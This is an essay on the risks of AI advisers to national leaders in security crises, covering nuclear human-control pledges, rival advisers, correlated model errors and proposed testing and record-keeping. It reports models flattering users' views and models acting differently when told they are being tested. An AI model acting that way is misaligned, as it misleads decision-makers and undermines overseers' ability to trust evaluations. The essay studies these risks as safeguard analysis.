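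Even a full set of papers might not show whether a model changed a decision. Suppose a model lists four options, an aide cuts one, and a president chooses from the other three. A historian who found the model's list could trace the chosen option to it, but would also need to know whether the staff would have thought of that option anyway. The case of the Chinese ship is easier to judge because officials reportedly cancelled the plan to board it when they found the chatbot's mistake, which suggests that the chatbot's answer had been the main reason for the plan.

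Such records may take a long time to appear. The 1990 study of the Soviet war scare took 25 years to come out.

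## Proposed safeguards for AI advice to leaders

Governments have to decide how leaders should use AI advice before the archives open. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, and some nuclear-armed states have already accepted one, a promise that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### Human control over nuclear use

The United States, Britain, France and China have made that promise in some form. The main texts differ in how much they cover:

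| Who and when | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems" |
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

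In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president can keep that promise and still rely on machines for almost everything that comes before the decision. Suppose one model reports that an enemy is fuelling its missiles, a second estimates that the enemy will probably fire them, and a third lists three responses, from which the president picks one. A human would still have controlled the decision, as promised, even if all three models were wrong and nobody had checked them.

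The wording of the three Western powers covers more, because it mentions the actions that inform a decision. But it calls only for human involvement, and an analyst could meet that standard by forwarding a machine's warning without checking it. None of these texts requires anyone to tell the president which warnings came from a model, or requires officers to check a warning directly against satellite and radar data. The Americans exposed the false alarm of November 1979 by making that check.

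The main argument for the promise is that a machine's mistake could otherwise start a nuclear war before anyone noticed it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) gives another argument, based on a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which technology and regional experts considered an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. At one point the experts had intelligence that China had taken humans out of some of its decisions, which a government might do openly to show that it would not back down. The experts could no longer tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each Chinese move, so they found it very hard to judge what China intended.

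Such confusion could be dangerous. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg that used a scenario in which an adversary's weapon accidentally killed Americans. Participants were more willing to retaliate if the weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved.

A promise of human control would remove some of this uncertainty if the other side believed it, but outsiders can't inspect a government's launch procedures, and a government that wants to look committed may even prefer to stay vague. These are good reasons not to count on the promise in a crisis, but it is still worth making. A responsible government gives up almost nothing by making it, and its own officers gain grounds to object to an automatic launch system.

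### Rival advisers and a machine that disagrees

That promise does not cover most advice to leaders. An older safeguard against bad advice is to have someone argue against it. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which advisers argue for rival options before the president, who listens like a judge and then decides. George set three conditions. No adviser should have a large advantage in information, staff, influence or bargaining skill. The president or a neutral aide has to supervise the debate so that unpopular options get a proper hearing. The advisers also need enough time to argue.

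The proposal was partly a response to advisers who agree too easily. The psychologist Irving Janis, also writing in 1972, used the term "groupthink" for this problem, in which members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives.

Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could reduce groupthink or make it worse. An assistant could argue against the favoured plan, suggest options that nobody has raised, and stop the group from fixating on the first option it hears. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 proposed humanitarian measures that the human players had overlooked. But officials who believe the system knows more than they do may all adopt its view, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict it. One expert at the Carnegie workshop compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

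When the organisers presented an imaginary assistant that listed military options and their likely consequences, the workshop's experts questioned it rather than deferring to it. They immediately asked how it worked and wanted to compare its suggestions with those of the people in the room. This is mildly encouraging, but they were specialists discussing a hypothetical system. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the effect on real policymakers to depend heavily on how much they have practised with the system and how well they know where it fails.

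George's first condition would be hard to meet. The department with the most money, which in Washington is likely to be the Defense Department, would probably own the best system. A diplomat arguing for talks would then face a general with a better-prepared case. The White House could give every department the same system, but any error in it would reach all of them.

Consulting several models helps only if their errors differ. If the errors are equally large and each pair has the same correlation, r, a standard formula gives the number of independent advisers that n models are worth when someone averages their estimates:

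independent advisers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose five models estimate the chance that a blockade will lead to war. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 3.6 independent advisers. If the correlation is 0.6, because the models learned from much the same text, they are equivalent to about 1.5, and consulting 20 models would raise that only to 1.6.

Nobody knows the correlation for crisis advice, since the true answers are unknown. The older of the two CSIS benchmarks suggests that it may be high on some questions and low on others. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that the eight models disagreed about how forcefully to act. Llama 8B, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2 leaned towards escalation, while Claude, GPT and Mistral leaned away from it. But all eight were more likely to recommend escalation when advising Western powers, so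 a president who consulted all of them would have heard disagreement about force but not about that difference between countries. Newer models did not show that slant, but they could share another that nobody has looked for.

Similar training matters less when officials use the models' arguments than when they count how many models agree. If one objection is that a port has no spare fuel, an official can telephone the port to check, and the answer won't depend on how many models produced the objection. Officials can therefore use models to look for objections, but agreement among several models should give them little reassurance.

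### When the machine agrees with the leader

Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in the TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". Leaders who have learned to discount flattery from an aide may not think to discount it from a computer.

Yarhi-Milo, dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, taught a course on crisis decisions with Hillary Clinton. According to Columbia News' *'Inside the Situation Room' Bridges the Gap Between Politics and Academia*, they have turned the course into a book. In an earlier book, *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she argued that leaders judge an adversary's intentions largely from their own beliefs and personal impressions, while intelligence agencies rely more on military capabilities. A prime minister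 who came home from a summit convinced that a rival was bluffing might include that belief in a question to a chatbot, which might then repeat it as a finding.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, gives this worry some support. But in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), sycophancy scores on diplomatic questions differed widely from model to model, so a government can't assume its own model is typical.

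*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side, from an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered its users and gave them a disproportionate number of arguments for whatever they already favoured, but on average its advice still moved them away from their first inclination. The vast majority of predictions in a survey of experts had got this wrong. People also did not prefer a more sycophantic model.

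For example, suppose a user favours a blockade for two reasons, and the model repeats those reasons, adds a third, and gives two new reasons against it. The user has learned one argument for the blockade and two against it. But a minister whose staff have already raised both objections learns only the argument in favour, and is flattered as well. The experiment is therefore more reassuring about people who would otherwise decide alone than about a leader with a full staff. Schwardmann also found that making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect.

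Staff could reduce the risk that a model's advice is skewed toward a leader's preferred method by telling the model the leader's aim but not the method. For example, they could ask how to keep a strait open without mentioning that the minister wants a blockade. A minister might object that this wastes time on options the government has already ruled out, in which case staff could ask twice, first without the preference and then with it. The preference may properly change which action the model recommends, but it should not change the model's estimate of whether the adversary will back down. If that estimate changes, it has probably been skewed toward the minister's preference.

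### Testing the parts of the job

Asking twice is a check on a single answer. In July 2026 Pozniak and Sania proposed a wider programme of testing before governments rely on these systems. They would start from the tasks that officials need done, and they suggest five:

| Stage | The model's task | What testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Map the actors, their interests and their limits | Omissions, sources, whether it marks what is uncertain |
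| Analysis | Detect signs of escalation | False alarms, lost caveats, resistance to deception |
| Strategy | List policy options | Trade-offs, legality, options that avoid escalation |
| Execution | Review draft agreements | Accurate citations, handling of ambiguous clauses |
| Monitoring | Track whether the parties keep an agreement | Sources, consistency over time |

For each task, researchers would write a "task card". A card for detecting escalation would describe the scenario, the real and misleading signals, and when the model should be unsure. The scoring rules would separate results that testers can mark directly from those that need expert judgement and those that nobody can settle. Where possible, testers would compare officials alone, the model alone, and the two together.

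Dividing the work makes such comparisons practical. Suppose an agency wants to know whether AI raises the share of correct answers from 70 to 80 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 290 independent answers from officials using the AI and another 290 from officials working without it. Although an agency will never see 290 comparable nuclear crises, it might collect that many checks of treaty clauses in a few weeks.

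Pozniak and Sania acknowledge the objections that governments may already run such tests in secret, that a benchmark can turn a political disagreement into a false technical answer, and that a better test can help someone build a better tool for coercion. They reply that they want to test limited tasks under human supervision, and that outsiders could examine sensitive systems in secure settings, using invented scenarios instead of secret ones.

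A harder problem is that a chain of reliable stages can still be unreliable. If each of five stages goes right 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the whole chain goes right only 77 per cent of the time. Pozniak and Sania would make an official accountable for each stage, who might catch an error before it reached the next. They would also compare the whole chain with the arrangement it replaces, which may have a worse record.

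Models can also behave differently in a test. Chupilkin found that a single sentence about testing made them much less willing to start a war. An agency could make its tests harder to recognise by mixing old cables with known outcomes into analysts' ordinary work. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

### The case for using AI in the National Security Council

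This testing takes time, and some specialists think delay is the greater mistake. Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias argue this in CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, written during the transition from President Biden to Trump. They complain that the council still shaped national security debates with Word documents and PowerPoint slides, while analysts in private companies worked with live data.

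The first proposal was for the outgoing and incoming teams to archive the papers that record the main debates between departments, especially decision memos and summaries of meetings' conclusions. A language model adapted to those papers and supplied with new intelligence estimates would summarise past arguments and draft questions for the departments, leaving the analysis to experts. An aide taking over policy on Ukraine could learn within an hour what the last administration had feared about escalation and which options it had considered. The model might then draft questions for the Treasury about the cost of a new sanction and for the Pentagon about how soon a particular weapon could arrive.

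This proposal may be the strongest case for AI advice at this level because it relies so little on the machine. The system's questions may expose gaps in a plan before anyone acts on it, and a poor question wastes only an official's afternoon. Staff can check its summaries against the original papers. The proposal also addresses weaknesses that Tanter and Beal described long before language models existed, such as the loss of knowledge when officials leave and departments' failure to volunteer options.

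Jensen and Macias also wanted models to list options using data from each department's current programmes, and to generate scenarios that would test a strategy for weaknesses. They wanted the president to order this early, because administrations settle the council's procedures within days of taking office. Trump issued his directive on them after eight days in 2017, and Biden after 15 in 2021.

An article in Lawfare goes further and treats a "Presidential Model" as inevitable. Without one, it argues, a president would fall behind company heads and even his own subordinates. It suggests that AI would have improved the intelligence Kennedy received in the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island. That is possible if the available reports contained clues that analysts had missed, but otherwise a model reading the same reports would have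 made the same mistake.

The archive proposal has a related weakness, because official papers contain only what people were willing to write down, and a summary of conclusions may leave out the argument that lost. Officials may write even less if they expect their successors' software to search their papers. The council could limit the damage by including only the formal papers that officials already write for the record, and by having the model link each statement to its source. Staff would also have to remember that somebody may have raised an objection in the meeting even if the model finds none in the archive.

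### Sources, caveats and records

The computer scientist Bryson (2026) also emphasizes links to sources in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, her published replies to a South Korean journalist. She thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder, because the sources they list may not be the ones that produced the answer. A reader can still check whether those sources support the answer, if someone sets aside the time. When Bryson showed an AI-generated picture in a talk, the slide gave the prompt and the name of the system, and she thinks leaders and experts should always try to do the same.

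In the Chinese ship case, a note that a chatbot had read the manifest and that nobody had checked its reading would have shown officers where to look first. But in Skitka's experiment, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reduce errors, and officials would probably soon ignore an "AI-assisted" stamp that appeared on half their papers. A note may work better if it identifies the doubtful claim, the document behind it and the person who checked it, because this gives the reader something specific to do. Somebody should test such notes on busy officials first.

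Caveats also need protection, because each person or program that shortens a report may drop some. If each summary keeps 90 per cent of the caveats in the previous version, 73 per cent remain after three rounds. A claim from a source that an analyst called "untested" may therefore reach the president as plain fact. Pozniak and Sania want tests to reward systems that preserve uncertainty and make trade-offs visible. Testers could measure how well a system preserves uncertainty by counting the caveats in a report before and after the system summarises it.

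An aide can ask a model the same question several times and show a leader only the answer the aide prefers, even when the prompt is shown with it. Suppose a minister wants a blockade, and the model advises against it 80 per cent of the time. An aide who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one answer in favour. The aide can then put that answer in the minister's folder, with an accurate prompt and the correct name of the model.

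Only a full record would reveal this. The system would have to save every question and answer automatically, along with the version of the model and the changes staff made to its draft. Inspectors could then see the four answers the aide discarded, and historians could eventually find out whether an option came from a model. Officials might respond by moving awkward questions to a private chatbot, and the records would attract foreign spies. Strict limits on who can read the records would ease both problems. Staff would also have a reason to keep using the official system, because it would have secret information that a private chatbot lacks.

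### Using the time saved

Checking sources and hearing rival arguments both take time, which AI is supposed to save. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, argued that AI could speed up commanders' decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh expected that AI might instead slow decisions in a crisis, because it gives officials more material to weigh and an adversary's AI may produce false material. In their scenario, a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even after officials had exposed the video as fake, public anger might have left them few options.

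Chivvis and Kavanagh think a slower decision could be worthwhile if officials use the extra time to consider more options. Suppose a government has six hours to answer an ultimatum, and normally spends four hours reading and two debating. A model cuts the reading to one hour but adds an hour of checking, which leaves four hours for debate. If officials move the decision up by two hours because the papers are ready, they still debate for only two hours. Leaders can avoid this by timing the decision by outside events, such as the end of the ultimatum or the arrival of a ship.

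The main danger of waiting, which Chivvis and Kavanagh recognise, is that a faster adversary may take the initiative. This danger is serious during a missile attack or a fast-moving cyberattack, but less so in a blockade, which may last for weeks and give leaders several chances to respond. When a warning leaves only 30 minutes, AI can't create enough time for George's kind of debate, so leaders need to have argued through their options before the crisis begins.
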